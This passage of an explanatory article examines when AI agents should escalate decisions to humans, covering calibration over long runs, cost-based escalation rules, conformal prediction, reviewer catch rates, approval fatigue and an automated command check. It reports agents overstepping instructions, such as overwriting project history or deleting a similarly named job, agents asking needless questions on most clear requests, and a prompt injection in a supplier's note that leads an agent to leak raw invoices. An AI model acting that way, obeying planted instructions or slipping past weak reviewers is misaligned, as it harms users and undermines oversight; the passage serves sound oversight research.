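Checking for surprising tool replies caught some of the false information. When the correct payment method had appeared earlier in the conversation, the false one was less predictable to the model than the true one in 30 of 31 cases. The false status gave no consistent signal, because recognising it often required reasoning about the shop's policy.

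The experiment shows how a false reply can produce agreement. If ten trial runs all receive the same wrong status, they may all cancel or return the wrong order. In this experiment, the database was still correct, so reading the order again just before changing it would have revealed the error. The experiment used a small model in one setting, and the replay forced it to follow a prepared sequence of actions, so the results don't show how many real runs would end badly.

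### Why reliable steps don't guarantee a reliable run

A gate could instead multiply the agent's reported confidence at each step. This can fail even if every report is perfectly calibrated, because one step's success may depend on another's, as in the earlier example of two steps that each had a 50% chance of success.

The formula for two models making the same error also gives the chance that two steps both succeed, with p₁ and p₂ as the steps' success rates. In the example, it becomes 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when the steps always succeed together and 0 when they never do. The correlation ρ can't be calculated from the separate success rates alone.

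This result depends on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues point out that one could count a step as successful only if the run can still reach its goal afterwards. If the second step always fails when the first achieves its own aim, the first would then never count as successful. Under this definition a run succeeds exactly when every step does, but an agent usually can't observe during a run whether success is still possible.

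In practice, an agent's errors tend to cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B attempt 512 simulated household runs and counted a step as wrong if it moved the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives an expected 49% of runs with no wrong step, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the expected figure was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

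They also asked agents at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The table shows the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent's model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions that need several searches | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −12 | +42 |
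| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30 | +83 |

All four agents became more overconfident. The Gemini figure for late steps rests on only 13 observations, but the household runs provide much more data. The overconfidence grew partly because long runs often fail and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

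An average over all steps hides the pattern because early underconfidence can cancel late overconfidence. Adjusting Qwen2.5-32B's estimates to match results from other runs cut its average calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but hardly changed the error at late steps. The same adjustment calibrated Llama's estimates but gave almost every run the same probability, so they couldn't separate successes from failures. A shop that corrects its agent's confidence from past runs should therefore check the corrected confidence at the step where the agent proposes a refund, since that step often comes late.

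Multiplied confidences can also seem more informative than they are. Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidence in each step of household tasks with random numbers and combined them the same way. The random scores predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92–0.94, compared with 0.90–0.96 for the real ones, because both depended on run length and failed runs were longer.

### What a gate can know early in a run

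Early warnings would be useful because mistakes can happen long before a run ends. In Lin and colleagues' household experiment, the Qwen agent made its first wrong step about a third of the way through a run on average. Its stated confidence in that step averaged 86%, but only 10% of the runs with a wrong step succeeded.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early uncertainty predicts failure when agents search the web to answer difficult questions. They used five models and three benchmarks. At each step, they recorded the agent's stated confidence and several measures based on word probabilities. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't improve early predictions.

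Comparing the answers from eight complete runs didn't generally beat the confidence stated at the last step either. For two models on two web-browsing benchmarks, discrete semantic entropy scored 0.80–0.84, while stated confidence scored 0.85–0.92. Semantic entropy did better on a third benchmark of expert-level questions. A gate can't use any of these comparisons for early warning because they require finished answers.

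The researchers attribute the weak early signal partly to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", with an average of 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is poor evidence about its final answer. Stated confidence was only weakly related to success before the last change of direction, and it became more informative afterwards.

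A gate that acted on these early scores would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. About 62% of all runs failed. Halfway through, flagging every run with a stated confidence below 80% caught 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the flagged runs went on to fail, slightly above the overall failure rate. At the end, the same threshold caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs had failed. Using a live gate would be harder still, because the halfway point of a run isn't known while the run is in progress.

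Early confidence was more useful in coding tasks, where commands change files and so limit what the agent can do next. At the halfway point, its AUROC was 0.66–0.78 for three models. A refund request probably falls in between, because the agent is free to change direction after the lookups but not after the refund.

For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. This gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run. A shop can't restart after paying the wrong refund, but it can make the agent complete its lookups and propose a specific refund first, so that the agent's last assessment comes before the payment.

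Li and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Their agents' final confidence averaged 65%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, so the shop would need to use past refunds to set its threshold.

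## When should an agent hand a decision to a human?

Even with good estimates from past refunds, a shop has to decide how much risk justifies interrupting someone. Outcome entropy isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't measure how bad each outcome is. Suppose the shop's agent plans two actions, each with a 10% chance of going wrong. It will send a customer a voucher, where a mistake would cost 5 dollars, and pay a supplier, where a mistake would cost 10,000 dollars. Both actions have an outcome entropy of 0.47 bits, so an entropy threshold would escalate both or neither. An action with a 90% chance of going wrong would also have the same entropy.

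### Weighing the risk against the cost of asking

A simple rule compares the expected cost of acting alone with the expected cost of asking first. It needs four numbers:

- p, the chance of the bad outcome if the agent acts alone
- L, the cost of that outcome
- q, the chance that the human prevents it when asked
- c, the cost of asking, including the human's time

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the human prevents a share q of the bad outcomes, which leaves an expected loss of (1 − q)pL, and the shop also pays c. Asking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − q)pL + c, which simplifies to

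q × p × L > c

The table applies the rule to the two actions, with a cost of asking of 4 dollars.

| | Voucher | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | $5 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss at a 10% risk | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Ask if the risk exceeds (human always prevents the mistake) | 80% | 0.04% |
| Ask if the risk exceeds (human prevents half of mistakes) | Never worth asking | 0.08% |

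At a 10% risk, the shop would spend 4 dollars to save at most 50 cents on the voucher, but it could save up to 1,000 dollars on the payment. The value of q matters as much as the risk, and a later section covers experiments that measure q.

The shop would need about 7,500 trial runs without a single mistake to show with 95% confidence that the risk is as low as 0.04%. Unless it has those runs or other evidence, such as a long record of similar payments, it should have the agent ask every time.

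### Costs that the rule leaves out

A human can also block an action that would have gone well. If this happens to a share w of good actions and costs B each time, asking pays only when

q × p × L > c + (1 − p) × w × B

Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and a reviewer refuses 5% of the correct ones, each of which costs 20 dollars in lost goodwill. Wrong refusals then add an average of about 1 dollar to the cost of asking the reviewer about a refund.

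Intervening can do more harm than good even when the warnings are accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent's success rate didn't change under the best version.

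Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a formula much like the one above. If p is the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it ruins, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening raises the success rate only if p, the share of runs that are failing, exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of successful runs it ruins. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% of them were, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. These interventions came from a model, so the figures don't apply to human reviewers, but a shop could run the same kind of pilot with its own staff.

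Handing a decision to a human also causes delay, which depends on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that can pass queries to experts with a limited queue. The best policy defers a query when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds a threshold that depends on the length of the queue. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the answer. In a shop, c could be several times as high on a busy Monday as on a quiet Sunday.

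Agents can also ask needless questions about clear requests. In one example from *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. The models in this study asked needless questions on 82–93% of clear requests. If each question costs 4 dollars, a shop with 1,000 clear requests a day would spend more than 3,000 dollars a day on needless questions.

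Some losses, such as the exposure of customers' home addresses, are hard to value in dollars, but the shop only has to decide whether the loss would exceed a threshold. If asking a human costs 4 dollars, the human always catches the mistake and the risk of a leak is 1%, asking is worthwhile when a leak would be worse than losing 400 dollars. For the most serious actions, the shop can use a fixed rule instead. Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations according to their level of risk. This can limit the worst harm even when estimates for individual actions are inaccurate.

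### Chow's rule and the value of information

The escalation rule extends Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of several categories. Chow's rule lets a classifier abstain instead of choosing a category. The penalty is 1 for a mistake and a fixed amount λ, less than one half, for an abstention. The classifier should abstain when its most probable category has a probability below 1 − λ. The escalation rule gives the same threshold when L = 1, q = 1 and c = λ.

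In Case B, suppose a wrong refund costs $20 and a question costs $4. Then λ is 4/20, or 0.2, and the agent should ask unless it is at least 80% sure. If the shares in its ten runs are a fair guide to what the customer wants, it is only 60% sure that the refund should be for the kettle, so it should ask.

Chow's rule leaves out whoever answers after the classifier abstains. Learning to defer, a later approach, includes that person's mistakes. As Lin and colleagues explain, the system should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The comparison of pL with (1 − q)pL + c has this form. Lin and colleagues also cite work showing that common ways of training a system to defer according to its confidence can miss the best policy, even with unlimited data.

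The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a decision. If the agent doesn't ask the customer in Case B, its best choice is to refund the kettle, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 20, or 8 dollars. If it asks and the customer answers correctly, the loss falls to zero, so the answer is worth 8 dollars, twice the cost of the question. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, asking has no value, even when the agent is very uncertain what the answer will be.

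In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into language-model agents, which weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, and its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort. Its main practical benefit is that a shop wouldn't need a new threshold for every type of task.

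Calculating the exact value of a question is difficult when its answer can lead to another question. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), which describes an automated receptionist, notes that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations. Considering one question at a time is simpler but can undervalue a question that helps only together with the next one.

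### How much would stepping in change the result?

A human can't always help when failure is likely. Suppose two of the shop's runs each have an 80% chance of ending with a wrong refund that the customer complains about. In the first, the agent hasn't paid yet and asking the customer a question would probably prevent the mistake, so q is close to 1. In the second, the agent has already made an irreversible payment, so q is close to 0.

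Lin and colleagues express this difference as the intervention advantage. For an intervention i after the events h, it is

A(i, h) = expected utility if i happens now − expected utility if the agent continues

Utility is the value of the result minus costs. If the intervention is a question and it affects only the chance of one bad outcome, the advantage is qpL − c, so the escalation rule is a special case. The general version also covers stopping the run, undoing a step or passing the whole task to someone else. A gate can calculate the advantage of each intervention and choose the one with the largest, or let the agent continue if none is positive.

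Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) introduced this definition in *Calibration Is Not Control* and tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, then tried three continuations from the same state: the agent carried on, an expert took over, or the run stopped. This showed the result of all three choices, whereas ordinary records show only the result of the choice someone made.

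In simulated household tasks, a high predicted chance of failure was a poor guide to whether the agent should hand over to the expert or give up. When the predicted chance was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was the best in 48%. A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but didn't improve decisions based on that confidence. The correction kept the confidence scores in the same order, so it couldn't separate runs that an expert could rescue from those that were already lost.

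Zhang and colleagues then trained two versions of the same predictor on the same information, one to predict failure and the other to predict the utility of handing over. The first version's choices lost an average of 0.51 points of utility compared with the best available choice, and the second's lost 0.09.

In another test, on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when a controller asked it to. A controller that used the predicted chance of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. One trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, partly because the available intervention was weak. The main agents were small models, and the expert was a stronger model or a perfect solver, not a person.

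A shop can't rewind a real conversation to try every option, but it could do so in a simulator. Alternatively, staff could take over a random sample of low-risk cases and compare the results with similar cases the agent finished alone. Zhang and colleagues found that using a quarter of their trial interventions kept 92% of the improvement, so the sample might not need to be large.

Timing also affects the advantage of asking a human. Lin and colleagues point out that asking can help most before the agent takes an irreversible action, while waiting can provide more evidence about whether help is needed. This is another reason to let the agent finish its lookups before asking anyone about a refund.

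### Asking when several options remain

A rule for handing decisions to a human can also control how often it fails without assigning a penalty to mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

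KnowNo works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

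The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose the designer collects 19 scenarios and wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. The designer scores each scenario by subtracting the probability the model gave to the correct option from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. If a new scenario of the same kind is ranked with these 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has at least a 17 in 20 chance, or 85%, of scoring no higher than the 17th lowest of the original 19.

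If the 17th lowest score is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. In Case B, the model might give the kettle 0.55 and the coat 0.35, so both stay in the set and the agent asks. If it gives the kettle 0.9 and the coat 0.06, the agent refunds the kettle.

This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse model produces larger sets, which lead to more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, the correct plan was still available about as often, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

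The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the action. The success rate is an average over scenarios, so the rate for one type of request could be much lower. The method also counts all failures equally, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time could meet its target even if its failures include putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

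The table shows results from two tests with real robots. The comparison method adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a target. Ren and colleagues set this target so that the two methods planned equally well.

| Task | Method | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up probabilities | 72% | 72% of steps |
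| | Never asking | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of scenarios |
| | Adding up probabilities | 75% | 81% of scenarios |
| | Never asking | 51% | 0% |

With KnowNo, the robot asked for help less often than with the other method and succeeded about as often. In the kitchen, it found the right plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but it couldn't always carry the plan out. It still asked many questions, with at least one in 92% of the sorting trials.

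### When two options have the same effect

KnowNo applies its threshold to options rather than outcomes, so the robot can ask a person to choose between two ways of doing the same thing. Ren and colleagues reduce this problem by prompting the model to write options with different meanings. For example, it should not offer both "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". But the model may still write equivalent options, and if two of them pass the threshold, the robot asks for help, which is the false alarm in Case A.

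Merging options with the same outcome and adding up their probabilities would remove this false alarm. The guarantee would still hold if the designer merged options the same way in the examples and in new scenarios, because conformal prediction works with any fixed way of scoring options. But mistakenly merging the kettle and the coat would hide the choice between them from the customer.

Different outcomes can also be equally acceptable. If someone asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite may do. Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases, so that, with the chosen probability, the set contains at least one acceptable option. But if both drinks are in the set, the robot still asks which one to fetch. Merging options by outcome wouldn't prevent this question, because fetching a Coke and fetching a Sprite have different outcomes. The system would have to know that the person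 has no preference. Matsnev uses a related test in the instructions for some website tasks, where a request gets an uncertainty rating of 0.5 if it leaves open a choice and the user probably has an unstated preference about it.

If a system certifies each step of a task separately with a 5% failure rate, the failure rate over ten steps could be as high as 50%. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kotte that instead builds prediction sets with one guarantee that covers all the stages together. They also describe a test by Yeke and colleagues in which robot agents tended to go ahead rather than ask, despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may produce a useful warning that the rest of the system doesn't use.

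### Combining disagreement with the chance of success

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, uses two signals to decide when a person should take over from a robot that learns by imitating people. The first is disagreement between several trained copies of the robot's controller about what to do next, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. The second is a low estimated chance of completing the task. Either signal can trigger a request for help, and the designer limits how often the robot may ask.

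The two signals catch different problems. All the copies may agree on a movement that usually fails, and only the estimated chance of success would reveal this. In an unfamiliar situation, that estimate may be unreliable, but the copies may disagree. KnowNo relies on the model's probabilities for the options and has no separate estimate of success.

Disagreement can still cause the false alarm in Case A. The false alarm is less wasteful while a robot is learning, because the person's actions become new training examples. But once a shop has deployed its agent, asking a person which lookup to use has little value.

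Researchers have since questioned the other parts of this design. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a low chance of success is not enough reason to hand over a decision, since it doesn't show whether the person could improve the result. A fixed budget also doesn't account for changes in how busy people are, whereas the threshold in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* changes with the length of the queue.

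### Acting cautiously under several theories

The methods so far rely on one estimate of the risk. An agent can instead consider several theories of how the world works and give extra weight to those that predict harm.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that judges each plan by its worst expected result over a set of plausible theories. The agent can defer to a mentor, who might be a human. Suppose a refund request times out, and a shop's agent must decide whether to resend it. The agent gives a 90% chance to the theory that the first attempt failed and 10% to the theory that it succeeded, in which case resending would pay the customer twice.

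| Choice | Value if the first attempt failed | Value if it succeeded | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the refund again | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Ask staff to check | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the average sends the refund again, while a pessimistic agent asks a human. A setting controls how many theories the pessimistic agent considers. If that setting excluded the theory with a 10% chance of being true, the pessimistic agent would send the refund too.

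Cohen and Hutter prove that, under assumptions about the agent's theories, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a type of event that has not happened before, even if the designer hasn't listed such events in advance. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to it falls towards zero. These results apply to an ideal agent that has to compare far more theories than any real system could. A pessimistic agent can be too cautious, because some theory may predict disaster for almost any useful action.

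*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, puts an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. A Bayesian system starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability for a while, but rarely to a very low level. If the true theory starts at 20%, the chance that its probability ever falls below 1% is at most 5%.

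More generally, let P₀ be the starting probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error that the designer accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following limit holds at every point in time and for every action:

chance of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (current probability of the theory × chance of harm under it) / (δ × P₀)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 95% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, and another has a probability of 5% and predicts a 1% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.00095 and 0.0005. With δ at 5% and P₀ at 20%, the limit is the larger product divided by δ × P₀, which is 0.00095/0.01, or 9.5%. This is very cautious, since the average prediction is only about 0.15%. If the second theory instead predicted a 50% chance of harm, the formula would give 250%, which is uninformative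 because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Another result from Bengio and colleagues gives a more useful limit on the chance of harm. If the system discards only theories whose probability given the data is below a cut-off smaller than δ × P₀, it will probably never discard the true theory. As long as the true theory remains, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance under any remaining theory, which is 1% in the first example. A gate could use this figure as p in the escalation rule. For the supplier payment, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 dollars gives an expected loss of 100 dollars, so the agent should ask.

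Both results require the true theory to be one of those the system considers. The designer also needs a starting probability no higher than the true theory's, even though nobody knows which theory is true. Current language models don't keep an explicit list of theories with exact probabilities. Several world models could serve as a rough substitute, but they may all leave out the same danger.

### What to ask

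Once an agent has decided to ask, it should ask a question whose answer would change the outcome. In Case B, the question is whether the customer wants a refund for the kettle or the coat. Each answer leads to a different outcome class, so a clear reply removes all 0.97 bits of outcome entropy. If the agent instead asked why the customer is returning the item, and four reasons were equally likely, the answer would provide 2 bits of information but none about which item to refund.

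It also matters whom the agent asks. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of making a mistake that costs 20 dollars. If the customer gives the right answer 95% of the time, asking them saves 7.60 dollars on average and costs 1 dollar. A member of staff who sees only "Refund order 1041?" can't tell which item the customer meant. If staff prevent one mistake in ten, asking them saves 80 cents on average and costs 4 dollars, so it isn't worthwhile.

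Some recent methods choose questions by how much each one would reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does this for agents that call tools, and argues that without such a measure, models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the arguments of a tool call. In one example, a user asks an agent to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number. An agent that checks the possible values of each argument can avoid the unnecessary question of which Alex the user means.

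Their system first has a language model propose possible tool calls and mark any arguments it doesn't know. It gives each call a certainty, which falls as the number of possible values for the missing arguments grows. If no call is certain enough, the model writes several questions, and the system scores each one:

value of a question = expected certainty of the best call after the answer − certainty of the best call now

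In Case B, the system would treat the two orders as equally likely, so the best call has a certainty of 0.5. The customer's answer would raise it to 1, so the question has a value of 0.5. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the value would be 0.4. Multiplying 0.4 by the 20-dollar cost of a wrong refund gives 8 dollars, the same value of information as before. The system also subtracts a penalty for asking about the same argument again, and it stops asking when no question scores high enough.

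Suri and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on tasks such as editing documents, booking travel and trading shares. The table shows results with GPT-4o. A tool call counts as correct only if its arguments match the expected ones.

| Agent | Unclear requests: correct calls | Unclear requests: questions per task | Clear requests: correct calls | Clear requests: questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
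| Standard agent that can ask questions | 43% | 2.68 | 61% | 2.15 |
| Agent that also sees the tools' possible arguments | 56% | 2.56 | 68% | 2.10 |
| Suri and colleagues' system | 60% | 1.39 | 72% | 1.08 |

Results varied widely between tasks, so the four-point gain over the second agent on unclear requests may be partly noise. The drop in questions is more convincing, but the system still asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

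The score treats every wrong call as equally bad, so a question about a $5 voucher would score the same as one about a $10,000 payment. It also compares calls instead of outcomes, so a question about which lookup to use could score well even though the answer wouldn't affect the refund. A shop could fix both problems by grouping the calls by outcome class and weighting each possible mistake by its cost.

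ClarifyGPT already compares outcomes in this way by writing questions from differences between programs, but it can't ask about an interpretation that none of the programs implements. An agent has the same problem if the customer wants a refund for a third order that the agent never considered. The shop can reduce this risk by adding an open option like KnowNo's fifth and asking, "Would you like a refund for the kettle, the coat or something else?"

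## Do human reviewers catch harmful actions when asked?

Asking a human reduces risk only if that person notices the mistake and stops it. In the escalation rule, q is the chance that this happens. So far q has been an assumed number, but a few recent experiments have measured how often reviewers stop an agent's harmful actions.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, where the agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

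The human reviewers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which reviews commands automatically in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). The following breakdown is inferred from the published figures.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

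The testers would have added little protection beyond the check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

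Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about lost files. The comparison also doesn't show how many safe commands the testers or the check would have stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They could be reviewing carelessly, or they could be reviewing carefully and finding that nearly every action is safe. Many users seem to want fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

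Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but this gap doesn't show that describing consequences improves review. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who declines a plan can tell the agent what to change. Plans and commands also differ in how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

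Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What the automated check knows about effects

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review. For other actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model considers the same information again with more reasoning.

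In a test of an earlier version, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions by Anthropic's staff, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the stages missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

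The check receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could bias it toward approval, or tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. It is instructed to judge an action's real-world impact instead of the command's wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates the script.

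Without tool results, the check can lack facts about an action's effects. If a command deletes whatever folder an earlier result named, the check can't identify the folder, so it blocks the deletion by default. Claude Code supplies some facts separately, including whether there is uncommitted work to lose and who can read the destination of a "git push".

The check uses these facts to classify an action as acceptable or not, but it doesn't estimate outcome entropy. It should block an agent that would delete a customer database in every run, even though that agent's outcome entropy is zero.

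The check can still catch some cases like Case B, where the customer doesn't say which order to refund. In one of Anthropic's examples of actions to block, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The action should be blocked because the user never identified the job, so the check doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent would have picked another one.

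### What weak review does to the escalation rule

Under the escalation rule, the agent asks a reviewer when q × p × L is greater than c. The table shows how the minimum risk p that justifies asking changes when asking costs $4 and reviewers are as unreliable as the testers.

| Share of mistakes the reviewer stops (q) | $10,000 supplier payment: ask if the risk exceeds | $5 voucher: ask if the risk exceeds |
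|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% | 80% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.24% | Never worth asking |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.29% | Never worth asking |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.80% | Never worth asking |

At a 10% risk, asking about the supplier payment is still well worth the cost. With q at 13.6%, asking costs 4 dollars and saves an average of 136 dollars. But this leaves 864 of the original 1,000 dollars of expected loss, so the shop also needs other protection, such as a limit on payments to new suppliers.

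The testers' 13.6% isn't a universal value of q. An accountant who checks a payment against an invoice may do much better than a tester who glances at a command.

The rule also treats q as fixed, but each question may make the next review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a gate that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. Although the second gate sends more actions for review, its routine questions use up attention the reviewer needs to catch the dangerous one. If q falls from 17% to 5%, the expected saving from asking about the supplier payment falls from 170 dollars to 50. A false alarm like the one in Case A, where the agent takes five routes to the same refund, can therefore make later reviews worse as well as take up the reviewer's time. The paper's results come from a model, not from an experiment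 with people.

### How agents can weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent gradually damages the abilities needed to supervise it. A user has to do their own work while checking the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

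Over time, people who delegate a task get less practice at it and may lose the skill to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop in which developers who train agents on users' approvals reward whatever tired users accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

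The decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with fatigue, but a single session can't show a loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI and automation, and on users' own reports, as evidence for that loss, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

Their remedies include changes to both the software and the reviewer's job:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
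- The agent completes a group of related changes, and the reviewer sees them together as a list of differences.
- The organisation plants known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action isn't someone who benefits from its approval.

A shop could measure its own q by planting errors, much as Anthropic's study did. If staff caught 60 of 100 planted refund errors, the shop could estimate q at 60%, give or take about 10 points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

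One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no display can make up for hours of continuous reviewing. Their proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test them together on people who supervise agents.

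### Showing reviewers the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of showing reviewers an action's consequences. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

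Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
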